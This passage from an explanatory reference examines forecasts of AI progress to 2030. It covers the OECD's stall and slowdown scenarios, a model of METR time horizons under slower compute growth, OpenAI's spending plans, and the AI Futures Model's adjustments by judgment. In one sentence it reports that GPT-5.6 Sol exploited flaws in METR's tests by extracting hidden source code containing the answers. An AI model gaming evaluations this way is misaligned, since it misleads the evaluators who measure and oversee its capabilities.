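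In "progress stalls", the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but they still make things up, lose track of long tasks and need detailed instructions. Companies keep finding new uses for these systems. The cause could be technical, if larger models and more training in reasoning stop producing gains and nobody invents a replacement for current methods. It could also be a shortage of compute or data, a sharp fall in investment, public caution or government policy. Hobbs and colleagues compare the stall to that of passenger aircraft speeds, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

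In "progress slows", the same obstacles reduce the gains without ending them. Investors see lower returns and put less money into scaling. By 2030, AI systems are useful assistants that can do well-defined computer tasks lasting hours or days, but they remain weak at learning new skills. The comparison is with antibiotics, which researchers discovered quickly from the 1940s to the 1960s and then more rarely as they exhausted the easy finds.

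Hobbs and colleagues built the scenarios from a literature review, interviews with nine experts and comments from a larger OECD group. Most of the experts' expectations for 2030 fell within "progress slows" or "progress continues", though some also found a stall plausible. The *International AI Safety Report* adopted the scenarios, but this adds little independent support because its chair, Yoshua Bengio, was one of the nine experts, and six of the others were among its senior advisers.

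No numerical model connects the causes to the outcomes. A reader can't look up how far investment would have to fall to turn a slowdown into a stall. The paper does contain a small calculation based on the length of tasks that AI systems complete half the time, but Hobbs and colleagues call it illustrative. For a stall, they double the current length and hold it there, which gives software tasks of about 4 hours. For a slowdown, they make each doubling take 30% longer than the one before, which gives about 2 days by mid-2030. If the trend continues, the figure is 24 days. (A day here means 24 hours of work, so 2 days is more than a normal working week.)

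Each scenario also has variants. In one version of the stall, AI systems keep improving at mathematics, coding and other narrow problems, but the gains don't spread to anything else. This makes the scenario more realistic and harder to refute.

### Whether a scenario needs a probability

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities because they consider the future too uncertain, and their experts had little confidence in their own predictions. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* gives a more practical reason. It uses scenarios to find policies that would work under many conditions, and says the scenarios "are not predictions". A ministry that tests a plan against all four futures may find a weakness it would have missed by planning only for the most likely one.

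A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong in some respect, so the probability that it happens exactly as written is close to zero. Forecasters can give a useful probability only to a class of scenarios, and the class needs boundaries. The OECD's four classes don't have sharp boundaries, and its paper says that they don't cover every possibility. For example, progress could continue until 2027 and then stop. Before forecasters can estimate the probability that progress stalls, they have to define how little improvement counts as a stall, and by what date.

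However, many decisions require at least a rough probability. Suppose a government could spend $10 million on a plan that would save it $200 million if progress stalled. The plan is worthwhile if the chance of a stall is above 5%. Officials don't need a precise figure, since an adviser who estimates 10% and one who estimates 30% would both recommend the plan. But officials can't tell from the word "plausible" whether the chance is above 5%.

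Scenarios without probabilities are also hard to score. The OECD's range runs from no progress to systems that surpass people at most things, so almost any outcome in 2030 will fall inside it. By contrast, Kumar and Manning's forecast could turn out to be wrong, and people could learn from the error.

Choosing which scenarios to include involves a rough judgment of probability, even when no numbers are given. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups its five scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off. The slowest, "Slow Burn", is a slowdown, and none of the five is a complete stall. The OECD gives two reasons to doubt a stall in its paper. Researchers will probably find some new methods, and even disappointing returns from scaling should bring some improvement. Both reasons suggest that a slowdown is more likely than a full stop, but the OECD never says so in the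 paper.

Bengio and colleagues do give probabilities for the opposite case, a sharp acceleration. They cite a pilot study on whether AI could soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median probability was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Forecasters could have been asked just as easily about a stall, defined by a measurable event such as a benchmark index rising at less than half its current rate until 2030. The scenario could then describe how that might happen. The answers would still have the usual weaknesses of expert judgment, but readers would no longer have to guess what "plausible" means.

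### The three forecasts in late 2026

| | Slow case | Central case | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, end of 2025 | 3 (Kumar and Manning, 5th percentile) | 7 (Kumar and Manning), 10 (Epoch AI) | 3 publicly known |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, end of 2026 | 12 (Kumar and Manning), about 10 (Epoch AI) | 24 (Kumar and Manning), about 30 (Epoch AI) | no reliable count |
| Largest cluster | $30 billion by 2030 | $200 billion by 2030 | one data centre costing $35 billion |
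| Capabilities | no change after 2025 (OECD) | none given | still rising in November 2026 |

The model counts are the hardest to check. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, but estimated that only two of them, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, were above 10²⁶. Grok 4 later became the third. The figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, and its likely range spans the threshold. Eight of the 33 models have no numerical estimate. When Epoch AI infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, it is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to move many models across the threshold.

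The true number is probably well above three. The chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁶ operations in under two days at 40% of their rated speed. The leading developers could all have crossed that threshold many times without publishing the details that would show it.

Epoch AI's conservative scenario for investment already looks too low. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a single Anthropic and Amazon data centre in Indiana at about $35 billion. That figure covers more than the chips and networking equipment in the forecast, and the site may never devote all its chips to one training run. But according to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, xAI's Colossus 2 has about twice the computing power of the Indiana site. Investment could still plateau, as SemiAnalysis's recent cuts suggest, but probably above $30 billion.

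The compute used in known training runs appears to be growing much more slowly than this. Under the forecast's assumptions, a $10 billion cluster in mid-2026 would support a run of about 2×10²⁷ FLOP. The largest publicly known run is still Grok 4, which used about a quarter of that. Developers may be keeping larger runs secret, or using their new chips for later stages of training, experiments and serving customers. Epoch AI's count leaves out later versions of the same base model, so it could match the conservative scenario even if investment and capabilities grow quickly. A low count is therefore poor evidence that AI progress has slowed.

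The OECD scenario in which progress stalls at 2025 levels has not happened. Its 4-hour limit for software tasks was probably out of date before the paper appeared in February 2026. The paper reports that GPT-5, released in August 2025, could complete 217-minute tasks half the time. At the usual rate of one doubling every seven months, the best models would have passed 4 hours about a month later, and by late 2026 they had certainly done so. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024.

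This rules out the main version of the stall as written, but not a stall that begins later at a higher level. It is weaker evidence against the variant in which AI improves only at narrow problems, because benchmarks are mostly short tasks with easily checked answers.

It is also too early to reject "progress slows". After one year, task lengths on the OECD's slow path are at most about a quarter shorter than on the continuing trend, and measurement noise could easily hide a gap that small. By mid-2030, they are one-twelfth as long as on the continuing trend.

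## METR's time-horizon trend under a compute slowdown

The OECD's slow path for task lengths assumes that each doubling takes 30% longer. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, instead derive a slow path from compute growth. In their model, if compute grows half as fast, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete also grows half as fast. Using OpenAI's own spending plan as the input delays some milestones by years.

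### What a time horizon measures

The task lengths come from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people need. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

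The 80% horizon, the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of success, is much shorter than the 50% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, lists a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

A 5-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

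METR's tasks are self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Forecasters often extend this trend to a one-month horizon, which METR counts as 167 working hours.

### From compute growth to horizon growth

The model has two equations. In the first, the horizon depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

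horizon = F(A × C)

F can be almost any smooth function. Suppose that 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by s%. Then

horizon growth = s × (growth of C + growth of A)

The second equation, which comes from the economics of innovation, describes how researchers improve algorithms:

yearly gain in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. The growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E, because faster growth makes ideas scarce, which slows progress, while under slower growth the expanding supply of experiments speeds it up again.

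Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, which gives

horizon growth = s × (1 + λ/β) × compute growth

OpenAI's compute and METR's time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates from about 2018 to 2025. If λ/β is fixed, s must also have been constant over that period. If s stays constant, horizon growth will remain a fixed multiple of compute growth.

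The paper estimates s at about 0.45 and λ/β at about 0.95, so the multiple is about 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon grows about 3.4-fold a year and doubles about every seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon doubles about every 14 months.

The proportional result depends more on the second equation than on the data. Compute and horizons would also have grown steadily if algorithms had improved at a constant pace regardless of compute growth. In that case, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by only about a quarter, because algorithms supply almost half of the growth in effective compute. Forecasters can't tell from the historical record which explanation is right, or how much algorithmic progress depends on scale.

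The derivation also assumes that algorithmic progress responds immediately to a change in compute growth. In the model, this adjustment takes months when compute is growing quickly and longer when it is growing slowly. Algorithmic progress would therefore slow gradually, and the delays would be a little shorter than the forecast shows.

### A test on two model families

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether s is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in each family share nearly the same algorithms, so differences in their horizons should come from compute. If s is constant, plotting horizon against training compute on two logarithmic axes should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

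The analysis used 30 data points, and most of the horizons were inferred from scores on other benchmarks. The Llama models were run on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than in METR's usual evaluations. After allowing for differences in starting level between model families and between benchmarks, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

The line flattened for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less data relative to their size. Developers of the models in METR's trend probably kept the ratio of data to model size closer to constant. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the amount a well-balanced training run would have needed to reach the same loss. This raised the R² to 0.949, but some flattening remained. With the adjusted figures,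 ten times as much compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

They don't consider this decisive, since it covers only two families. It also tests only the first equation. The forecast depends on whether a research team's algorithms improve more slowly when the team has less compute for experiments, and nobody reduced a team's compute to find out.

Their estimate of algorithmic progress in Ho's survey, which the paper puts at about 3.5-fold a year, is based on the same slope. Unlike many of the other estimates, it includes post-training.

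### OpenAI's spending plan as the slow path

Whitfill and colleagues drew their figures for OpenAI's past compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, excluding compute used to serve customers. They converted dollars to FLOP using estimates of which chips OpenAI used, what the chips cost and how fully it used them.

The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. It assumes that chips will keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate and that compute growth after 2030 will stay at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and then slows.

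Under a compute slowdown, AI models reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than under the simple trend.

### Why distant milestones slip further

An example with invented numbers shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the best system has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour, and both double every six months. After two years, compute growth halves, so each further doubling takes a year.

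| Milestone | Doublings needed | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours at 50% | 3 | 1.5 years | 1.5 years | none |
| 128 hours at 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 years |
| 512 hours at 50% | 7 | 3.5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 512 hours at 80% | 9 | 4.5 | 7 | 2.5 |

The first four doublings happen before the slowdown. Each later doubling takes six months longer than it would have without the slowdown, so the delay in reaching a given horizon depends on how many doublings remain when growth slows. The 80% horizon starts two doublings behind, which adds a year to its delay. If compute growth fell to a quarter of its earlier rate instead of half, each later doubling would take 18 months longer and all the delays would triple.

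The published delays fit this pattern. At 50% reliability, a one-week horizon arrives two years late and a one-month horizon four years late. A working month is about four working weeks, or two doublings, so each doubling adds about a year of delay. The horizon on the slow path therefore doubles roughly every 19 months instead of every seven. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was a sixth of its 50% horizon, a gap of 2.6 doublings, which explains most of the extra three years of delay at 80% reliability.

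The seven-year figure is less reliable than the four-year one because METR doesn't measure the 80% horizon separately. A note on the limitations of METR's original study, written by one of its main authors, warns that the 50% and 80% horizons both come from the same two-parameter curve. A model that gets better at the hardest tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon.

### Research labour and falling returns

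The model treats experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms, so it leaves out research labour as a separate constraint. It also leaves out a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their forecast to a world where compute is the bottleneck and no such acceleration has begun.

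An appendix adds labour to the model. Algorithmic progress then depends on both experimental compute and research staff, with about two-thirds of the weight on staff. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. If that continued while compute growth halved, horizon growth would fall by about 45%, instead of 50% in the model without labour. The difference is small because training compute still lengthens the horizon directly, and because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute.

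AI systems that do research could change this result. With the same weights, if compute growth dropped from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to make up the loss. No company can hire that fast, but the number and quality of its AI agents might grow at that rate.

There is some evidence that AI labour already matters. METR examined progress at Anthropic with unusual access to internal information and found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). AI systems doing research probably caused most of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of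 the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this properly. The finding also comes from a period when compute was plentiful, so it doesn't show that automated researchers could keep up the pace with fewer chips.

Another appendix models the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data by letting s fall as compute grows, which fits the data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability then arrives seven years late instead of two, because each doubling of the horizon needs more compute than the last and more of the necessary growth happens after the slowdown starts. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that their main delay estimates are a lower bound if returns fall and an upper bound if returns rise.

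### Giving the slow path a probability

Whitfill and colleagues call their scenario mainly illustrative and attach no probability to it. They published a web tool that projects the time horizon for any compute path, so a forecaster could run several paths and weight them by probability.

Two paths are enough to show the effect. Suppose the one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in mid-2029 if the trend continues and in mid-2033 on the slow path. Each date is the centre of a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of one year on the trend and two years on the slow path. (The spreads and weights are illustrative.)

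| Weight on the slow path | Probability by the end of 2030 | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | mid-2029 | late 2030 |
| 10% | 85% | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| 30% | 68% | early 2030 | spring 2034 |
| 50% | 52% | late 2030 | early 2035 |

A 30% weight moves the median by only about six months but the 90th percentile by three and a half years.

OpenAI's projection should probably get a high weight, because it was the company's own plan and companies rarely show investors a pessimistic one. In September 2025, the continuing trend was arguably the optimistic case and OpenAI's projection closer to the central one. A downside scenario would then need a third path, in which OpenAI spends less than it planned. If compute stopped growing entirely on that path, horizons in this model would stop growing too, and the probability that the milestone never arrives would be the probability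 that the halt is permanent.

### The forecast against 2026 measurements

The predicted slowdown starts around 2028, so nobody can test its effect yet. But METR's newer measurements make the assumption that horizons grow at a constant rate look less plausible than it did in 2025.

In January 2026, METR released a larger set of 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend (METR, 2026). The doubling time was still 196 days since 2019, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. At the 89-day rate, horizons grow about 17-fold a year. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so on a logarithmic scale horizons were growing about twice as fast as compute. In the data that Whitfill and colleagues used, the two had grown at almost the same rate.

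The next table starts from Opus 4.5's horizons and shows when a one-month horizon would arrive at each rate if growth never slowed.

| Doubling time | One month at 50% | One month at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | August 2028 | January 2030 |
| 131 days | September 2027 | August 2028 |
| 89 days | February 2027 | October 2027 |

At the fastest rate, both milestones come before 2028, so a slowdown starting that year would delay neither. The delay therefore depends as much on growth before the slowdown as on the slowdown itself.

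Early 2026 results fit the faster rates better. The long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of about 8 hours for the best model in April 2026, but METR estimated about 17.4 hours (95% interval 8.5 to 55) for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra considered that forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

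Part of the acceleration may come from how the time-horizon scale works. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a one-hour horizon in early 2025. But growth stayed fast afterwards. Even if Mythos Preview's true horizon was only 8.5 hours, the best horizon had doubled about every 130 days since Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

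Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, may also have sped up horizon growth. Developers quickly expanded it from a small share of their training compute. They can't repeat that increase once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, so horizon growth could fall back towards its old pace even if total compute kept growing normally.

### How far the measurements can be trusted

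METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is less than a tenth of the one-month milestone. Professionals have completed only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities, although the results were consistent with progress staying roughly on trend.

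GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had run in the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. METR (2026) found that the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how it treated these attempts. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

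The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the estimated horizons. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size equals 1.2 doublings, which would shift a milestone by about eight months on the long-run trend and by almost two years on the slow path.

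The gap between test tasks and real work could matter far more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If AI's horizon on real work is 33 times shorter than on tests, it needs about five more doublings to catch up. Those would take almost three years on the long-run trend, but about eight years if they all happened at the slow path's pace. A compute slowdown would then delay AI's progress on real work by more than the delay given in the paper.

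### OpenAI's later spending plans

OpenAI has raised its spending plans since Whitfill and colleagues wrote. The headline of the report they used put the company's computing costs at $350 billion. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors it was targeting about $600 billion by 2030. That figure reportedly rose to $750 billion in July (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*), and a presentation from the same month put it at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The plan relies on revenue growing about tenfold (Shilov, 2026, *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*).

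If the $350 billion and $856 billion figures cover the same kind of spending, and research compute in 2030 rises by the same proportion, the model gives time horizons about 2.2 times longer. On the slow path, this would bring later milestones forward by nearly two years. The gain would be smaller if OpenAI used much of the extra compute to serve customers, because the model doesn't count that compute.

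Signed contracts support a lower figure. The brokerage Bernstein added up OpenAI's disclosed computing agreements and estimated spending of $614 billion by 2030, assuming every project goes ahead on schedule (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). Yearly spending under these contracts peaks at $184 billion in 2031. OpenAI could sign more before then, so the peak isn't a forecast of its total spending. But if spending leveled off there, compute would grow only as fast as chips improved, and the slowdown would come a few years later than in the paper.

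OpenAI also has to find funding, as it expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). SemiAnalysis had already removed 6 GW of OpenAI's capacity from its forecast for 2028, when the original slow path begins to diverge from the trend.

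## The AI Futures Model and its authors' adjustments by judgment

The AI Futures Model centres on the possibility that AI systems speed up AI research, which Whitfill and colleagues left out. However, compute in the model also grows more slowly after about 2030. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, released the model in December 2025, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland each ran it with their own parameter values, then adjusted the resulting dates by judgment. They published the dates from before and after these adjustments, which few forecasters do.

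The first milestone is an automated coder. An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

### From chips and staff to an automated coder

The model measures progress in effective compute. To estimate how much an automated coder needs, it converts METR's time-horizon trend into a trend in effective compute and extends it to the required horizon, which is a guess. In December, Kokotajlo's median estimate was an 80% horizon of 3 years and Lifland's was about 125 years, which is 5.4 doublings longer.

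This requirement sets the pace of automation. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve and reaches 100% when the automated coder arrives. Human and AI coders run experiments on the company's chips. Research effort is the amount of experimentation multiplied by "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Algorithmic efficiency ("software efficiency" in the model) then grows as in Whitfill and colleagues' second equation, with research effort in place of experimental compute. In this model, better software also raises effective compute, which automates more coding and speeds up research again.

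The model assumes that the company splits its chips in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders, so a chip shortage slows all three. Extra coders make up for only part of the loss. With the default settings, four times as many coders are only twice as useful, according to a summary that the researcher Thomas Kwa posted under the announcement.

### Random draws and linked parameters

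The model has 33 parameters. Data supports the values of some, and its authors call the rest "intuitive guesses". The most influential parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. If it does, growth is superexponential. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa notes that changing this parameter alone could move the model's date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. When Kokotajlo made every doubling equally hard, the date moved from 2029 to 2034.

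The median date of the Monte Carlo runs can differ a lot from the date the model gives when every parameter is at its median. The two would match if only one input were uncertain and lower values of it always meant later dates, but they needn't match when many inputs are uncertain. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that several newspapers mistakenly compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median-parameter date in the new one.

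Some of the draws are correlated, so if coding ability improves quickly in a run, research taste is more likely to improve quickly too. In 17% of all runs, better taste alone would make each doubling of AI's research speed-up take no more than about 70% as long as the last. The share is 35% among runs that reach a superhuman coder (a stricter milestone than the automated coder) in 2027. Some of that difference would exist even without the imposed correlation, because certain parameters affect both stages.

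The correlation also makes slow coding progress more likely to coincide with slow progress in research taste, so forecasts for milestones that need both have a longer late tail. Kokotajlo isn't sure the overall pattern is right. If an automated coder arrives late, companies will have far more chips by then, and the next stage could go very quickly.

The model uses projected series for compute and human labour, with one value for each date, so its random draws probably never produce an early collapse in investment. A forecaster who fears such a collapse has to change the series or adjust the output.

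### How much of the delay came from slower inputs

The new model's dates were three to five years later than those of the model published with AI 2027 in April 2025. With Lifland's median parameters, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder if horizon growth was superexponential, and September 2028 if it was exponential. The new one gave December 2031. Kokotajlo and colleagues divided the larger difference, about five years, among four causes.

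| Change since the AI 2027 model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI in research before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Counting compute for experiments as an input to software progress | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |

Only the second row is a downside revision of the kind this reference covers. The third row also concerns compute, but that change would have delayed the forecast even if chip supply had kept growing at its old pace, because the old model treated researchers as the only input to better software.

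The largest delay in the forecast came from correcting the old model's treatment of automated research. The old model left out diminishing returns, so if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast, however hard new ideas became to find. It also overestimated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived, and a bug caused about half of that overestimate. The authors say that changes to the model affected their views more than new evidence about AI did.

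### The criticism of the AI 2027 model

Outside critics had already found problems in the old model's code. One complaint was that its forecast barely depended on how capable AI systems were at the start. In 40–45% of its simulations, horizon growth was superexponential in a way that strictly limited the total time.

Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. An infinite number of doublings then takes 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months. If a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years, an AI system that starts with a 4-hour horizon gets there in 29 months. One that starts at 15 seconds, almost a thousand times shorter, takes 36 months. If every doubling took 4 months, the gap between them would be 40 months instead of 7.

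These runs largely determined the early and middle percentiles of the forecast. A forecaster who thought METR's tests greatly overstated the abilities of current AI systems could enter a far lower starting horizon and get nearly the same median. One poorly explained assumption outweighed the data, and this was the only reason the model looked robust.

Kokotajlo replied that the scenario's date had begun as a personal median, based on arguments about training AI agents and a crude early version of one of the models, and hadn't come from the finished model. The criticism therefore weakened the model more than the scenario it was supposed to support. In July 2025, Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model and a METR study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The AI Futures Project later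 acknowledged that AI 2027 had overestimated how much AI was speeding up work in early 2025.

The new model still uses superexponential growth, and some readers still object. One commented that a software engineer's whole career might contain ten years of actual engineering, so an AI system that reliably completes ten-year tasks would already be superhuman, and the time horizon doesn't need to become infinite. In the AI Futures Project's reply, Kokotajlo defended the assumption by arguing that AI should eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, but he called an exponential trend with a lower requirement for an automated coder "reasonable anyhow". Users of the model can choose that version.

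Kwa built a simpler model with eight parameters and no time horizons. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research is late 2032, and most of its runs reach that point by the early to mid-2030s. Its parameters all follow triangular distributions, which have fixed endpoints, so it can't produce dates close to the very late ones in Lifland's forecast. Kwa doubts that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers arriving only after 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. A forecaster building a downside scenario needs the probability of a stall and has to estimate it outside the model.

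### What Lifland and Kokotajlo changed

| Forecast, December 2025 | Model's output | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland: automated coder, median | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Lifland: automated coder, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
| Kokotajlo: automated coder, median | 2029 | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo: AI that matches the best human researchers, median | 2030 | 2031 |

Lifland gave two main reasons. The model probably had unnoticed mistakes and limitations, and Lifland expected these, on balance, to make its dates too early. The model also assumed that data progress keeps pace with algorithmic progress, but data could be scarcer, particularly if developers can't fully rely on synthetic data.

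Kokotajlo's intuition was that an automated coder was less than five years away, and he had private information that also pointed to earlier dates. But to be cautious, he moved everything back a year. He also widened the distribution at both ends, with a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians for an automated coder were only about two years apart, but the tails of their forecasts differed much more. Lifland gave a 10% chance that even an automated coder wouldn't exist by 2085. Kokotajlo gave only a 6% chance that AGI, a more demanding milestone, wouldn't exist by 2050.

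Lifland's judgment sometimes made the forecast slower, but for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, Lifland moved the median about 1.5 years earlier than the model's output. Lifland made this change because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

### Why the 90th percentile moved by 23 years

Lifland's median moved about a year and a half later, and the 90th percentile moved 23 years later, partly because it was further away to begin with. Counting from the end of 2025, the median wait grew by about a third. The same proportional increase would have moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to about 2074, but Lifland put it another 11 years later.

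A small chance that the model is badly wrong can have this effect. An example is a lognormal distribution of waiting times that matches the model's median and 90th percentile, mixed with a chance that an obstacle missing from the model prevents an automated coder from ever arriving.

| Chance of a permanent obstacle | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | late 2030 | 2062 |
| 2% | early 2031 | 2069 |
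| 5% | mid-2031 | about 2088 |
| 10% | early 2032 | never |

If there is a 5% chance of total failure, the new median is the date by which the original distribution gave a 52.6% probability, and the new 90th percentile is the date by which it gave 94.7%. Many simulated dates fall close together near the median, so the 2.6-point increase moves the median only about six months later. Dates in the tail are so spread out that a few percentage points cover decades. A 5% chance of total failure would explain the change in the tail and about a third of the change in the median, though Lifland didn't derive the adjustment this way.

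Slower growth in inputs lengthens the tail further. Kwa approximates the model's compute series after 2030 with growth that falls steadily from 2-fold a year to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. The next table shows how long each tenfold increase in compute takes on that path, assuming growth stays at 1.25-fold a year after 2058.

| Tenfold increase after the start of 2030 | Date reached | Years taken |
|---|---|---|
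| First | mid-2033 | 3.4 |
| Second | early 2037 | 3.7 |
| Third | spring 2041 | 4.1 |
| Fourth | late 2045 | 4.7 |
| Fifth | late 2051 | 5.7 |
| Sixth | early 2060 | 8.5 |

Suppose a forecaster decides that the milestone needs ten times more compute than the model assumed, with software unchanged. The milestone slips by 3.4 years if it would otherwise have come at the start of 2030, and by 8.5 years if it would have come in late 2051. The difference is probably larger in the full model, because slower growth in staff and fewer chips for experiments also hold back software. The AI Futures Project says that evidence for later dates can leave its authors less certain, partly because the same uncertainty gets "smeared out over more years".

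### Whether forecasters should adjust a model's output

The best argument for adjusting is that models leave things out, and their authors often know roughly which way the omissions skew the results. Lifland had already made such an adjustment to the AI 2027 model. Its median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland published 2030 because the model might be flawed or missing something. The model later turned out to have a bug and to lack diminishing returns, both of which had made its dates too early. In December 2025 Lifland thought that 2030 looked closer to the truth, but the evidence for this is mostly a newer model by the same team. Nobody will know which date was better until a superhuman coder arrives or 2030 passes without one.

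These adjustments are hard to check. Lifland published a list of every adjustment considered, which is more than most forecasters do, but a reader still can't calculate why the answer is 2085 and not 2075. The authors also hadn't agreed on what their adjustments covered. Their supplementary notes implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns such as government intervention, but some authors were assuming there would be none.

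An adjustment can also count the same slowdown twice. A commenter suggested that creating very long tasks for training and testing would become a bottleneck. Lifland replied that the forecast already reflected this in the judgmental delay for data shortages and, to some extent, in a less optimistic value for the parameter that controls superexponential growth. Each may cover a separate part of the slowdown, but outsiders can't tell whether they overlap.

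A forecaster can reduce the risk by first running the model with the slow inputs, recording the change, and only then adjusting for what the inputs leave out. Lifland's first reason, unknown errors, fits this approach well because no parameter can represent them.

### What happened to the forecasts in 2026

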